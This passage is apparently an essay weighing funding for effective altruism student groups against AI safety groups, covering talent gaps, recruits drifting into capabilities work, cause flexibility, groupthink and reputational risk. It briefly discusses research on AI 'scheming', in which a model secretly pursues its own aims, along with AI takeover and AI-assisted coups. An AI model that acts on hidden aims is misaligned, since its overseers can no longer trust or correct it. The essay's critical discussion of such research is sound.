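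Jeyapragasan had a related, low-confidence impression that the students most involved in AI safety groups were asking how they could reduce existential risk as much as possible, rather than which part of the problem was most intellectually stimulating. He still worried that he might be underestimating how much strong ethical commitments matter for long-term career plans, compared with urgency or amazement at what AI can do.

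Part of his worry was that the selfish case for working on AI risk may not hold up. Suppose one person's career lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in ten million (an invented number). If she mainly wants to survive, she has gained almost nothing and could probably do more for her safety by driving less. If she counts all eight billion people equally, the same career saves 800 lives on average. Someone who joined out of fear for herself might work this out and leave. But many people stay in jobs because they like the work and their colleagues, so fewer may leave than we would expect from the arithmetic.

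A commenter on Jeyapragasan's post thought that application numbers miss one of EA's strengths, which is that people who join often give it a decent part of their lives and stick with it. The commenter said nobody yet knew whether AI safety recruits would do the same. Another, replying to Gledhill, said that a community with similar values helps people who have already changed careers keep to their plans, especially in workplaces that reward very different things. Neither gave retention figures, and a fair comparison would need to follow both sets of recruits for several years.

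### Researchers and generalists

Most of the 2023 case for AI safety groups was about technical talent. By 2026, several people who run AI safety programmes thought other skills had become scarcer. Clay (2025) argued in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* that most programmes select and train researchers, even though the field's greatest shortage of people isn't in research.

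In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) use "generalists" to mean people such as programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and leaders of organisations. They counted about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else. The estimates of roughly 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows in 2026 come from these counts. The paper also estimates that the existing routes for field-builders lead to only five to ten hires a year.

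The three had spoken with about 30 senior people in the field. Many organisations they knew would get dozens of qualified applicants for a research job but between zero and five for other jobs, even when hundreds applied. They thought each additional researcher was adding less than before, especially outside the top tenth. They were also announcing a residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Outsiders can't check the figures because the three didn't name the organisations.

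If they're right, an AI safety group that attracts many good technical students is worth less than it seemed in 2023. It still has value, since an olympiad winner may well end up in that top tenth, but a funder now has to ask which kind of outreach produces people who can run things.

EA groups plausibly attract generalists, since their members come from many subjects and their organisers practise managing events and volunteers. One commenter on *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, whose experience was mostly in educational programmes, would look for generalists among people who had run introductory EA study groups or events. The commenter considered this a decent though imperfect sign that someone thinks carefully and works well with others. The reply was that outreach so far had focused "very intensely on EA and AI safety group organizers".

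Recruiters seem to want people who have organised a student group, and they look in both EA and AI safety groups. That is some evidence for funding student groups over large online courses, but it doesn't favour EA groups over AI safety groups.

AI safety groups may have more trouble than EA groups keeping their organisers in field-building. According to 80,000 Hours, most participants in Pathfinder, the Kairos fellowship for people building AI safety groups at universities, have gone on to pursue research roles, even though their experience suits them to field-building. Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field pushes potential founders and field-builders out by giving research more respect. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder himself. An EA organiser with no technical training has less reason to move into research, but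 nobody has published a comparable figure for EA organisers.

Some EA organisers became AI safety field-builders. Jake McKinnon led Stanford's EA group before joining 80,000 Hours, and Jeyapragasan also ran an EA group at Stanford. Kidd says his EA group gave him practice in running projects. All three chose this path when there were few AI safety groups to run, so a funder can't infer from their careers which kind of group would produce more people like them today.

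Student groups may be the wrong place to look for the people AI safety organisations most need. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline keeping up?* (2026) drew on seven interviews and one written response from staff at AI safety organisations, mostly in field-building and governance. They described plenty of keen junior applicants and a shortage of senior people who had spent years in operations, management or policy elsewhere. Members of either kind of student group would need many years of work after university to gain that experience.

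EA still helps some people get hired. Personal connections were the most common route into these jobs, and completing an EA-related fellowship used to reassure employers that a candidate shared their values and knew the basics. The interviewers found that employers now interpret this credential less consistently, as AI safety develops an identity separate from EA. Their sample was small, and both interviewers and many of the people they had spoken to informally were trying to enter the field as generalists.

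How much this matters depends on how long an experienced outsider takes to learn the field. Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One reader doubted this, unless the newcomer gets a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter who recommended EA organisers had struggled to hire from outside because familiarity with the field turned out to matter a lot. If a few weeks are enough, organisations can hire managers from charities and government and don't need a movement to supply them. But people who have already spent years around EA or AI safety groups have a real advantage if learning the field takes much longer.

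AI safety outreach doesn't have to be technical either. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) describes Praxis, an invitation-only event that introduced champion debaters from the organisers' networks to AI safety. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* also lists an August 2026 announcement of a workshop for experienced professionals moving into the field. There seems to be demand for this. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026), a follow-up to the April interviews, reports on conversations with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to enter the field. If programmes like these work, a funder can recruit generalists without paying for general EA outreach.

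### Recruits who build more powerful AI

Some recruits end up working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Funding their recruitment may therefore increase the AI risk that the funder was worried about.

In 2023 several readers of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* said they had seen people interested in AI safety take or consider jobs in AI capabilities. One knew people who had gone through AI safety outreach, couldn't find safety jobs or didn't want them, and went to work on capabilities. Another knew recent graduates who were applying for both kinds of job. A third had heard MATS participants talk or joke about having to work on capabilities if they didn't get safety jobs.

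There weren't enough AI safety jobs in 2023. *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), written while the newly founded Apollo Research was hiring, reported that Apollo had many more good candidates than it could take and that training programmes were also rejecting great people. Training more researchers without creating jobs for them would cause the field to lose more people.

The best figures on how many people move into capabilities work come from MATS. In one analysis of its alumni, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, that is about three people in capabilities for every 100 in safety. A later figure, from tracking alumni over time, was one in capabilities for every eight in safety, or about 12 per 100. The two figures may be based on different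 definitions, but a rise would make sense, since people have had more time to change jobs. MATS also selects people who are already fairly committed, so a student group could easily lose a larger share to capabilities.

Defenders of safety field-building often argue that it can leave the world better off even if many recruits go into capabilities work, because safety is the smaller field. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 people to each. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. With these starting numbers, the ratio falls as long as more than one recruit in eleven goes into safety.

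The ratio is a sensible measure if dangerous AI arrives after capabilities researchers have done some fixed amount of work, *W*. *C* capabilities researchers take *W* ÷ *C* years to do this. In that time, *S* safety researchers do *S* × *W* ÷ *C* years of work, so the total depends only on the ratio of *S* to *C*. In the example, dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner, but safety researchers do 43% more work before then.

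A better ratio needn't mean lower risk, though. Passing laws and negotiating treaties takes time, and extra safety researchers may not make up for having 5% less time. AI companies may also hire the most able recruits, because they can pay far more than safety organisations. If each of the 500 capabilities recruits did as much as ten ordinary researchers, capabilities would gain the equivalent of 5,000 people, and the ratio would be back at 10 to 1.

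Safety research can also speed up capabilities. A method that makes today's systems follow instructions more reliably makes them more useful and easier to sell, and it may fail on systems much smarter than people. Some critics think a lot of safety research is like this. If they're right, many of the people counted as safety researchers are partly doing capabilities work.

People who run these programmes tend to think it is tolerable that some of the people they attract go into capabilities research. Jeyapragasan guessed that outreach would still be beneficial if it produced more than ten median capabilities researchers for each median safety researcher, because so many people were already rushing into AI. A more recent guess from MATS puts the break-even point nearer 100 to one, though ten to one "isn't crazy". Both are intuitions from people whose work depends on the answer. Still, the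 observed ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would have to be many times higher to reach even ten to one.

The founding of the AI companies is harder to include in this calculation. Some people in the field argue that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people to take existential risk seriously. They think that if outreach is responsible for those companies, it has probably done much more harm than good so far.

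Others reply that if outreach is to blame for the companies, it also deserves credit for the movement that worries about them. That movement has worked on the problem for years, has a public record of altruistic motives, and is one of the few groups people now turn to for advice about AI. Without it, the same technology might have arrived a little later, but with the world much less prepared. Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm but expects it to be very positive when thoughtful, well-informed people run it.

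The disagreement depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because those companies exist, which nobody can measure. It matters less for the next grant, because AI now attracts so much money and attention for other reasons that one more student group will hardly speed up its development, whatever earlier outreach did. A funder who is still worried can check what jobs people take after each programme. Jobs that reward building more powerful systems are a worse sign than jobs that reward helping others understand what is going on.

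EA outreach may also lead people into AI capabilities work. One commenter on Jeyapragasan's post thought that university AI safety groups rarely make people interested in AI who weren't already, and that EA groups might do so more often. If a computer science student was always going to join an AI company, attending a safety course first doesn't add to the number of people working on capabilities. But a student does add to it if they planned to work on malaria, learned about AI from an EA group, retrained in machine learning and then took a capabilities job. However, EA recruits may be more committed to reducing risk, and so less likely to take such a job. Nobody has published figures comparing how often each kind of outreach leads people into capabilities work.

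## Breadth of thinking and the freedom to change cause

A funder who blames EA for helping to speed up AI might want to move money from EA groups to AI safety groups. In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, Koehler thought this would increase the danger of speeding up AI, because AI safety outreach would grow while facing less pressure from sceptical EAs asking whether it did any good.

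Koehler argued more broadly that people who aim at the good in general, and who spend time with others who do the same, can more easily ask whether their whole field is a mistake. A researcher at an AI safety organisation can tell her colleagues that an experiment won't work, but it is much harder to tell them that theField itself is a mistake, especially if none of them chose it by asking how to do the most good. Koehler admitted that EA had sometimes encouraged groupthink by accident, but she expected separate fields to be worse.

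She also thought a general community makes it easier to change fields. Many people wrongly assume they must work on a problem for years before they can contribute to it, and regular contact with people from other fields weakens that assumption. It also makes people more likely to notice questions that fall between fields, such as how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, and to take up odd new problems that don't have a field yet.

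This flexibility matters most when the first allocation of people turns out to be wrong. Suppose a funder recruits 70 people to work on AI and 30 to work on pandemics, then decides five years later that an even split would have been better. If the recruits are what Koehler called "up for grabs", 20 of them can move from AI to pandemics. If they belong to separate professions and won't move, the funder has to find and train 40 more people for pandemics to match the 70 working on AI.

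### Who would admit that their cause matters less?

A commenter on Koehler's post thought that organisations devoted to one cause have poor incentives to look for the truth about it, because everyone who works there shares certain beliefs and an organisation that says its problem has become less important weakens its own case for funding. The commenter thought standards had already begun to decline to some degree, but preferred not to name organisations, so readers couldn't check.

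The commenter gave a positive example of a research team whose members worked on different causes with different methods. This mixture encouraged the global health researchers to consider riskier projects and the climate researchers to compare climate change with other threats.

EA groups can have incentive problems too. From 2018 to 2021, CEA's Community Building Grants programme judged local groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs. The programme's former manager said in 2026 that this had been a mistake, because it gave organisers a strong incentive to push members towards careers that CEA would recognise as impactful, whether or not the members agreed. Many organisers also gave one-to-one career advice, and their funding could depend on what the people they advised decided to do. The former manager couldn't say how much this had affected the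 advice.

The same former manager thinks a focus on growth has made EA less truth-seeking, because it's easiest to recruit people who already agree with the community's conclusions, and those who share its principles but not its conclusions tend to drift away. CEA, which has chosen to remain principles-first, does some things that work against this, such as running a contest for criticism of EA. The manager regards these as partial fixes to a system that otherwise makes EA less truth-seeking.

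This supports McCurdy's objection to using EA groups to steer people into particular careers. A group that steers people this way loses some of the openness that made it worth funding. An AI safety group at least tells students from the start which problem it wants them to work on.

### Feedback from concrete work

Another commenter on Koehler's post wanted more effort to go into specific fields because people who discuss EA in the abstract can easily fool themselves into thinking they are doing good. People who work on a concrete problem build expertise and find out sooner when they are wrong.

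That seems right for malaria, where a charity can count infections. In AI safety, a researcher may find out within weeks whether her method catches today's models lying, but she can't observe whether it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* gives the scarcity of feedback as one reason AI safety groups should care about careful reasoning. Concrete work therefore corrects people's beliefs about methods much better than their beliefs about whether the field is worthwhile.

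Specialists do argue about their methods. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a dispute over mechanistic interpretability, one branch of interpretability research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later announced that it was effectively pulling back from some of its work on the subject. Specialists can apparently change direction within their field without considering whether to work on a different cause, such as malaria.

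### What an AI safety group can teach

Jeyapragasan argued that AI safety groups can teach much of what EA groups teach. A student who wants to reduce AI risk still has to choose between technical research, policy, advocacy and other kinds of work, and should be willing to change plans when something isn't working. Asking which disasters humanity could never recover from also leads naturally to moral philosophy and what people owe future generations.

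But he admitted that the AI safety groups he knew hadn't emphasised truth-seeking as much, and that doing so felt slightly unnatural. He also thought a group was unlikely to prioritise well or keep a good culture unless the people running it were strongly motivated to reduce existential risk. So an organiser can add these lessons to an AI safety course, but a funder shouldn't assume that the course will include them.

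Some courses have become broader since then. BlueDot now runs one on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. Its readings cover the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the EA movement, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that he was very happy to see this but thought BlueDot could go a lot further.

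For a funder who is already confident in AI as a cause, choosing well among AI projects may matter more than comparing AI with other causes. A commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* thought that many people compare causes until they reach AI safety and then stop comparing. The commenter cited the money and effort still going into mechanistic interpretability despite serious doubts about whether it reduces existential risk. An EA course could help with this, but only if its graduates keep comparing projects after they've taken a job.

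Another commenter had been at a university where the AI safety group was "way more exciting and serious and intellectually alive" than the EA group. The commenter's self-described caricature was that people who wanted to act on ideas joined the AI safety group and those who wanted to talk about them joined the EA group. But the AI safety group's early leaders had EA values. This was in 2022, when almost everyone who thought about AI safety had heard of it through EA or the rationalists, an overlapping community interested in better reasoning. The account is some evidence against assuming that EA groups have the better culture, but it can't show how an AI safety group does without leaders who have EA values.

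### Groupthink in both communities

AI safety has become quite insular, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Many researchers, funders and staff at AI companies live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live together or date each other. Researchers often publish online without waiting for peer review, partly because they think powerful AI may arrive soon. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, said it was much easier to choose someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger.

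A group of researchers quoted in the article worried that this affects the science. They compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of about 50 years ago. The ape researchers wanted to find language, and they read too much into what the apes did. Most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon, so they may be making a similar mistake. The critics take the risk seriously and want more careful evidence for that reason.

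Groupthink in AI safety doesn't show that the field needs more EA. Much of the field's money already comes from donors with strong ties to EA, and many of its researchers came through the EA community. If EA's habits of questioning reliably prevented groupthink, they should have helped here. Nobody knows how insular the field would have been without them, so they may have helped somewhat, but they clearly haven't solved the problem.

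EA may also be losing people who could challenge its views on AI. Some members who work on other causes say they now get less from its conferences, because most of the people they meet work on AI and can rarely help them. They are going to conferences in their own fields instead. Other members reply that funding for global health and animal welfare is growing and that there are plenty of jobs. Both could be true, since a person can have a well-funded job in global health and still have little reason to attend EA events, where an AI researcher might have heard her objections.

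Nobody has published a comparison of how well people reason, or how willing they are to change cause, after joining an EA group versus an AI safety group. In a 2022 Twitter poll, 70% of respondents said that EA was an ideology, but respondents were self-selected and the poll didn't test their reasoning.

A funder could get better evidence by asking applicants to both kinds of course to rank several causes and explain what would change their minds, then asking again two years later. The funder would also need answers from applicants who didn't get a place. Some people who work on EA outreach think its material mostly attracts people who already reason this way and teaches them little. If so, an EA group could be full of open-minded people without having made anyone more open-minded, though it might still be useful for bringing them together.

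### What flexibility is worth

Being able to change cause is valuable only if the best cause might change. Koehler thought that greater confidence in AI as a cause, if justified, was a strong reason to move money towards AI safety, and suspected that this might be the real disagreement. Someone who is sure that AI matters most arguably loses little by giving up breadth.

This can be put into numbers, all of them illustrative. Let *p* be the probability that AI stays the top priority. A specialist is worth 1.0 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. A generalist, here meaning someone prepared to change cause, is worth 0.8 if AI stays on top and 0.6 if it doesn't. Their expected values are:

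specialist = 1.0*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

generalist = 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*

The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, so the generalist is worth more only when confidence in AI is below that. At 50% confidence, the generalist is worth 0.70 and the specialist 0.60. At 90%, they are worth 0.78 and 0.92.

The threshold moves a long way when one input changes:

| What changes | Generalist is better below |
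| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% |
| Generalist is worth 0.9 if AI stays on top | 80% |
| Generalist is worth 0.6 if AI stays on top | 50% |
| Generalist is worth 0.4 if AI does not stay on top | 50% |
| Specialist is worth 0.4 if AI does not stay on top | 50% |
| Specialist is worth nothing if AI does not stay on top | 75% |

These figures all assume that a generalist and a specialist cost the same to recruit. If recruiting one generalist costs as much as recruiting one and a half specialists, the threshold falls from 67% to 30%. At two specialists it is about 14%, and at three the generalist is never the better buy. A large difference in cost can therefore favor specialists even when there is serious doubt about AI.

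The generalist's value of 0.6 also depends on them changing cause when the time comes. Koehler (2023) explained in *Half baked idea* why many people wouldn't. Changing career often means accepting a more junior job and lower pay. People hate to feel that they have wasted their earlier training, and 80,000 Hours sees this even among people in their twenties. Children and ageing parents make a stable income and location more important. A successful senior person may also be too busy to notice a better opportunity.

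Koehler suggested a pledge to keep track of the most pressing problems and seriously consider moving when something very promising comes up. Pledgers would advise and encourage each other. She thought even committed EAs might need this, which suggests that an introductory course won't keep people flexible for 40 years. If only half the generalists would switch once AI is no longer the top priority, and the rest are then worth no more than specialists, the average generalist is worth 0.4 and the threshold is 50%.

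People can also switch causes too readily. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that people who have spent years building skills and contacts can lose influence if the community encourages them to move on too soon. MacAskill replied that movements often do less good than they could because they get stuck on old priorities, and he expects more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries.

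If he's right about the pace of change, confidence in AI as a cause isn't quite the number a funder needs. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that AI will stay the top priority but thinks there is only a 60% chance, if it does, that a specialist's particular kind of AI work will still be among the most useful. The chance that the specialist is still in the right place is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. That is below the original threshold of two thirds, so the funder should prefer the generalist. (This assumes that the specialist can't easily move to other AI work, which a good AI safety group might be able to change.)

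### Problems that AI safety doesn't cover

MacAskill thinks that work on AI itself now needs people with EA's breadth, because he argues that a good future depends on more than stopping AI systems from taking over. People need to work out whether AI systems can suffer or benefit and, if so, how to treat them (AI welfare). They also need to decide how AI systems should behave, including how far the systems should simply follow instructions and how far they should have good values of their own (AI character). He also lists AI persuasion, AI-assisted coups, and the governance of space, among other issues.

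Few people are preparing to work on these problems. AI safety has MATS and other fellowships, and MacAskill estimates that some technical safety jobs start at around $1 million a year, including shares. Many of the other areas have almost no established way to enter. He thinks they particularly suit people who take ethics seriously and change their minds quickly, so recruiting such people would generally do more good than adding another technical safety researcher. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he still considered AI character one of the most important and most neglected influences on how things turn out.

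He proposed that perhaps 30% or more of the material in EA courses should cover areas outside AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. About 15% of people in the movement would mainly work on these other areas for now, rising to 30% or more over time. EA would still be broad, but much of that breadth would be within AI.

A commenter's example shows why even someone very worried about AI takeover might want this. Suppose there's a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that the future loses most of its value even if it doesn't. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Completely solving either problem raises it to 10%. Halving both dangers raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and would probably be easier than completely solving one.

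The result depends on the second danger being large. MacAskill gave an example with a 90% risk of takeover, in which the other problems would remove half of the remaining value. The future is then worth 5% of the best possible future. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise this to 50%, while halving both problems would raise it to only 41%. He still favoured working on both, because he thought halving both was probably easier than eliminating one. But if trustworthy AI would solve most of the other problems, funders should mostly fund work on making AI trustworthy.

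Several readers doubted that a funder should send people into these areas yet. One thought that digital minds and AI character may matter about as much as AI safety, but said they offer even less mentorship and feedback. Newcomers, in this reader's view, could easily do nothing useful or push a young field in a bad direction. The same reader thought that EAs overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. MacAskill agreed that the areas can't absorb many people yet. He expects most of those interested to follow other careers for now and switch later, but Koehler's worry about whether people do switch applies here too.

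Covering more causes also doesn't guarantee a wider range of views. A commenter who works on several of these topics said that EAs tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, and to think in terms of individuals, which may be a poor way to understand how AI will change cultures or what it would mean for an AI system to have an identity. The commenter would probably choose not to double the number of people in these areas if the recruits leaned consequentialist. MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only home for this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it.

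Another commenter doubted that anyone could solve some of these problems without a long pause in AI development, and feared that people whose jobs and status depended on having solutions would make it harder to build support for a pause. A broad movement can develop the same stake in defending its own answers as a single-cause charity.

MacAskill also reported an argument that EA-minded people do better work within AI safety, because they look for important things that nobody is doing. He quoted a list of prominent researchers with ties to EA, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, and said many of the better examples were too sensitive to publish. The list is weak evidence, since people in EA took AI risk seriously long before most others did and had more time to become prominent.

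His case for improving EA's culture doesn't rely on that list. He sketched it with a formula from economics:

*V* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

*V* is the good that EA does, *K* its money, *L* its labour, and *A* its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent *α* sets how much money matters relative to labour. If money and labour both double, so does the benefit of a 10% improvement in *A*. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth is tied to AI, so he thinks improving how EA uses its resources is now more valuable than adding to them. He doubts that metrics would help much with this, so it is hard for a funder to know whether a programme has improved *A*.

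MacAskill thinks the shift on campuses from EA groups to AI safety groups has probably gone too far, partly because university is an unusual time when people can explore big, strange ideas in depth. Zabel, who in 2022 had recommended putting more emphasis on existential risk and less on EA in outreach, agreed that the shift had gone too far. The best counterargument MacAskill has heard is that AI safety is booming, and a campus with only an EA group would miss the opportunity. Where possible, he would have both groups on the same campus, hold joint events, and get the AI safety group to cover more of the neglected problems. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that the team was open to funding field-building in more of these areas than it received applications for.

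## Reputational risk under either name

The joint events that MacAskill recommends would tie an AI safety group's reputation to EA's. Since FTX collapsed, people have made four claims about the harm the EA name can do: it repels recruits, it attracts reckless people, it lets a scandal in one cause area damage the others, and it gives opponents of AI regulation a target. A funder should judge these claims separately, because fixing one problem may not fix another. For example, leaving "effective altruism" off a poster might bring in more students, but it won't stop a journalist from finding out who paid for it.

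### Does the name repel recruits?

In 2023 Jeyapragasan thought several scandals had justifiably hurt EA's reputation, while AI alignment was getting a lot of positive attention. He counted this as a reason to move money towards AI safety groups. But the damage among students at top universities was much smaller than he had expected, because most of them saw FTX as a story about crypto. He also cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX.

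That 20% is hard to interpret, because many people who say they have heard of EA haven't. YouGov reported, from a survey of 1,000 people, that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA, but Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* that this was very unlikely. In its own earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% claimed to have heard of EA, but only 2.6% still seemed to know of it after the strictest checks, and even that was probably a bit high. If the 20% describes everyone who claimed to know of EA, the share among people who really did could be much higher.

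A recruiter may care more about whether FTX comes to mind when someone hears of EA. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that, of 233 people who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. CEA also asked university organisers how worried they were about their group's reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect from it.

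These questions would miss a student who heard of EA at school, thought worse of it after FTX and never came to a meeting.

Existing members' average satisfaction with the community did fall, from 6.99 out of 10 shortly after the collapse to 6.77 around the end of 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Rethink Priorities survey. The drop is small, but people who had already left probably didn't answer.

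Rethink Priorities later tested the names in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (November 2024), noting that people had been arguing about them with almost no data. It found that people generally liked specific causes, such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness, better than broad ideas like EA. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well, and "longtermism" consistently did worse than the other terms.

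One of its pilot studies asked about 1,200 people in the UK to rate each idea on a seven-point scale. The sample was weighted to match the population on age, region, education, 2024 vote and a few other factors. Beforehand, traders on the prediction market *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?* gave EA a 66% chance.

These results favour advertising under the name "AI safety", but people who like a phrase won't necessarily apply for a course, and a national sample contains very few likely recruits, such as maths olympiad winners. The five-to-one gap in applications at MIT is more useful to a recruiter, but it can't separate dislike of EA from interest in AI. An organiser could do that by writing two adverts for the same AI safety course, only one of which mentions EA, and sending each to a random half of a mailing list.

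Most Americans probably had no opinion of EA until recently. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Of these, 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but the researchers estimated that only 1% to 2% really had. Students at top universities are surely more likely to know of it, but many must still have arrived without a view.

That survey came before September 2026, when EA became national news in the US, so the evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. Zachary Robinson, whose job as head of CEA includes being encouraging about EA, told AFP that it was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, pointing to attendance at the October conference in New York. He thought the attacks had made people curious (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

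Students at the University of Pennsylvania have also revived their EA club, and 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) described its first general meeting. But *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Pirate Wires, claimed that scandals had led many effective altruists to renounce the name. If so, some of the damage is among people who still do the work but no longer want the label.

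### Does EA attract reckless people?

Another Bankman-Fried would be harder for a movement to survive than unpopularity with some students. According to Koehler, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, feared that building EA in general attracts people like Bankman-Fried and makes them more powerful.

Wenar (2024) put it much more strongly in a Wired essay, calling Bankman-Fried "the perfect prophet of EA". There's some evidence that EA mattered inside his company. Fortune (2024) quoted Michael Lewis, who wrote a book about Bankman-Fried, as saying that EA had drawn FTX's leaders together and was "extremely serious to them". So EA probably helped Bankman-Fried find capable and loyal staff, but this doesn't show it made him more likely to steal.

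It isn't clear that he believed in effective altruism. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* interpreted his exchange with a journalist after the collapse as an admission that his altruism had been a cover for seeking wealth and power. If he was sincere, EA courses may need to explain more fully why good ends don't excuse fraud. If he was pretending, better teaching wouldn't have helped, and the community should have checked how he ran his business before celebrating him.

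Koehler thought this was a fairly weak reason to prefer separate fields. She guessed that a field whose mission was to save the world from a catastrophic pandemic would attract similar people at roughly the same rate, because they are drawn to high stakes and big ambitions. She also expected the same precautions to work about equally well in both settings. Against her own view, she noted that EA's focus on doing good in general is associated with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act has the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Utilitarianism may appeal to people looking for permission to break rules. She called her answer speculation.

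The history of the AI companies gives her some support. In October 2026 The Economist made EA its cover story, with a leader that Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The leader called the movement "admirable, but dangerous" and argued that EAs helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood AI's dangers should control its development. The Economist's greatest fear was that plenty of EAs in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with the technology.

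An AI safety course that leaves out EA could still produce people who think they have to win the AI race because everyone else is worse, since someone could reach that conclusion from arguments about AI alone. But Bankman-Fried and a handful of AI companies are far too few cases to tell which kind of outreach is riskier.

### Unlike causes under one label

Karnofsky also complained that EA combines global health, catastrophic risks and longtermism in a way that made sense to him but confused many other people. The label seemed to him "self-righteous and, for lack of a better term, punchable".

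Koehler quoted an internal message from Niel, a colleague at 80,000 Hours, who said that bundling emphasises the claim that EA's causes matter more than other people's, which invites attack. If one group just wanted advanced AI to go well and another just wanted to prevent pandemics, more people could support them without having to argue about longtermism. Niel also thought bundling makes bad publicity in one area more likely to spread to others.

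Critics do seem to group AI safety and EA together. An essay in The New Atlantis illustrated EA's loss of reputation with Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for treaties limiting AI development, enforceable by airstrikes on rogue data centres, and then with Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at his crypto exchange. The two have very little in common apart from the EA label.

A clearer example came in September 2026, when a memo attacking EA circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House wrote the memo. It accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, which brought research on whether farmed shrimp suffer into a dispute about AI policy. The memo named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people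 who built the network, and it also mentioned veganism and abortion without directly connecting them to him.

Reputational damage can also spread from AI safety to EA. Robinson had to explain to AFP that it would be false to say EA is AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. A donor who only wants to buy mosquito nets may not want to have to explain this.

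Koehler replied that asking which problems matter most is one of EA's most attractive features. She said that ranking causes draws criticism because it is confrontational, but that it also makes EA more interesting and more open about its priorities. She had noticed that people who wrote favourably about EA often seemed fascinated by this side of it. She suspected that some people had become less willing to be "punchable" after FTX, and thought it was sometimes worth being attacked for what you believe. But she admitted she might be generalising from herself, since this was a big part of what attracted her to EA.

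The better label may depend on the audience. A student who likes arguing about priorities may join because EA compares causes, while a congressional aide who wants advice on AI may have no patience for a debate about shrimp welfare. That favours the AI safety label for work with officials and leaves more room for the EA label on campus.

### Whether to pay student organisers

In December 2024, as part of changes to its student group funding, Open Philanthropy decided to stop offering stipends to undergraduates who organised groups part-time. It had to weigh a measured benefit against its grantees' reputation. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, called this a tough decision and explained the evidence on both sides.

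In surveys, organisers said on average that stipends increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours worked. Rose described the effect as substantive but not enormous, though some organisers couldn't have done the work without the money. Organisers also said that people on campus often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention the money because of how it might look. At the time, US undergraduates typically got $21 to $27 an hour for work that most student societies leave to volunteers.

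Rose thought about organisers' pay in terms of "weirdness points", the idea that people will put up with only so much strangeness before they stop listening. Organisers already have to explain unusual ideas about EA or AI, and he didn't want them to have to defend being paid as well. Open Philanthropy kept paying for food, retreats and sometimes offices, where it thought the benefits better justified the costs. It also kept stipends for graduate students organising groups outside EA, since paying them is more normal and their time is usually worth more.

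Suppose, for illustration, that a stipend lets an organiser attract 50 students to a course instead of 40. If hearing about the stipend puts off a fifth of them, 40 are left, so there are no extra students. If it puts off a tenth, 45 are left. At $24 an hour for ten hours a week over 30 weeks, the stipend costs $7,200, or $1,440 for each of the five extra students. Rose published neither the size of the gain nor the share of students put off, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

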